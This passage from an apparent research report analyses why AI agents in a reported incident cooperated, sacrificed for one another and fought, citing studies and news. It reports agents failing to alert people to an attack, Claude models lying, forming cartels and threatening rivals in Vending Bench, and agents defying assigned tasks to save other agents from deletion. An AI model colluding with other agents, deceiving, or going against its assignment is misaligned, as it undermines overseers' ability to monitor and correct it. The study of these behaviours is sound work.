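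None of the agents alerted a person, and only three to six seem to have considered it, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. This result is discouraging for proposals that rely on AI systems to expose one another, though nobody had offered these agents a reward for it.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators had no access to the internal research model that ran the rest. The quoted reasoning is fairly direct evidence that some agents gave up their chances for others, but it is less certain how common this was.

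### Could training explain both?

i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (November 2026) reported three possible explanations that Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, gave for the sacrifices. Developers train models to be agreeable, so the models may give in when others keep pressing them. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of people making sacrifices for a group. Or developers may have trained these agents in teams and rewarded them for the team's success.

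The last explanation has some support. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. An agent with this training might treat a message from a stranger as an assignment. *Reward sacrifice generalizes*, an online essay, argues that ordinary cheating can't explain the sacrifices because an agent that loses its run gets no reward. Its hypothesis is that training sometimes rewarded agents for losing points to help their team, so they might keep doing it where nobody rewards them.

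Anderson also points out that the agents were a selected group. They probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 1,200 may have been unusually ready to join in.

The best evidence that training can produce alliances comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. After Anthropic trained Claude models on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, they lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in the simulation. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. That change is stronger evidence of a cause than an explanation offered afterwards. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 5, still broke truces and made up bids from suppliers in a vending simulation.

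Training might explain the fights over migration as well. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks despite obstacles, and an agent that has learned to get past broken software may treat another agent as one more obstacle. Anderson suggests that such overeagerness could cause conflict even where agents are meant to cooperate. If this explains the fights, the agents may never have compared fighting with making a deal.

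Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name. Similar reasoning doesn't always lead copies to cooperate, though. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

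Agents may also have some regard for other AI systems. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a study from two University of California campuses in which agents, without being told to, went against their assigned task to try to save other agents from deletion. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models. The paper measured only behaviour that looked like concern, and says it is unclear whether concern for other agents drove the cooperation in the Hugging Face attack.

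Changing the stakes could help distinguish a trained habit from bargaining. An agent that is bargaining should help less when it has to give up more to do so, and should demand more when its partners can't do without it, while an agent that helps out of habit might do neither. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 showed more regard for others when it had to give up less to help them, so its behaviour isn't a fixed habit that ignores such sacrifices. This doesn't prove it was bargaining, since a kind agent may also help more when it has less to give up.

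Testing whether agents would hold out for more requires agents that lose something by settling for less. Giving them different owners would be a start. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, used agents that each had their own owner, machine and email account. Such agents can build up different histories and obligations, although copies of one model would still have the same training.
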